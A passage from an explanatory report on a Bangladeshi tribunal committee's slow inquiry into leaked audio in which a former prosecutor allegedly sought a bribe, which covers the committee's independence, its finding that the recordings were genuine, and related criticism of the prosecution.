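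The committee is not independent of the office it is investigating. The new chief prosecutor, Aminul Islam, heads it, and DigiBanglaTech lists the other members as three prosecutors and a research officer at the tribunal. Two of the prosecutors joined on the day Talukder left, so they had not worked alongside him. Aminul Islam's position is more awkward, because the speaker in the recordings reportedly calls him "reasonable" and expects to gain influence under him. He has denied any knowledge of the episode, and the speaker's praise is not evidence against him, but it raises a question about his impartiality that an outside investigator would not have faced.

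Iftekharuzzaman of Transparency International Bangladesh said the affair could undermine public trust in the tribunal and make it harder to hold the real perpetrators of the 2024 killings to account, according to Prothom Alo's *Judicial process may face trust crisis*.

The committee's first reported finding came on 21 April, when Aminul Islam said it had identified the voices as those of Talukder and a member of Chowdhury's family. "It is not AI, it is genuine," he said in Prothom Alo's *Audio of prosecutor demanding Tk 10m is ‘genuine’*. He told reporters that the committee had found nothing else so far, that it was still examining whether any money had changed hands, and that its report would go to the law ministry.

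This counts against Talukder's reported claim that the clips were fabricated, and it agrees with the newspapers' checks. But the chief prosecutor did not explain how the committee had tested the audio, although his office had a forensic expert who could have done it. He also said the alleged promise was of acquittal, whereas Prothom Alo had reported an offer to secure bail, which only releases a defendant until the case is decided. A published report with full transcripts could resolve this discrepancy.

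Bangladesh's Penal Code covers a public servant who attempts to obtain a bribe as well as one who receives it, so whether anyone paid may matter less than the committee's attention to it suggests. A finding that nobody paid would not settle whether there was an offence, which only a court could decide after hearing Talukder's answer to the recordings.

Two days later Aminul Islam again promised the report "soon". *Anti-graft drives in AG's office, ICT prosecution signal accountability push* (Ashikuzzaman, 2026) reported that the committee was by then also looking into another prosecutor's claim that an accused person's wife had visited a colleague's chamber with a heavy bag, raising suspicions that it held money.

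The committee had still not finished its inquiry into the former prosecutor in late July, when Human Rights Watch criticised the tribunal's standards of fairness. The judges had by then framed charges against Chowdhury and 21 others, whose trial was due to start on 6 August. Human Rights Watch also found that witness statements in the case shared passages almost word for word, including one that appeared in fourteen statements. The copying is separate from the alleged request for money, but both concern whether the prosecution prepared the case honestly.

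Aminul Islam rejected the criticism as one-sided and influenced by the defence. He told Manab Zamin that similar crimes naturally produce similar testimony. He also said that the inquiry should cover both sides of the recorded conversations, and that someone had planned the calls to discredit the trial. He argued that if this was bribery, the law held the person offering the money and the person taking it equally responsible. The committee can fairly examine the family's motive, since they admit that they kept the conversations going to record them. But wanting to collect evidence doesn't make the recordings false, and his own committee had already called the audio genuine.

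On 3 November 2026 bdnews24.com reported in *দেশ ছেড়েছেন সাবেক প্রসিকিউটর সাইমুম?* that the inquiry was unfinished nearly eight months after it began. Aminul Islam said Talukder was under no travel ban. As of 5 December 2026 there was no public report of a final finding by the committee, a criminal charge against Talukder or a court ruling on the allegation.
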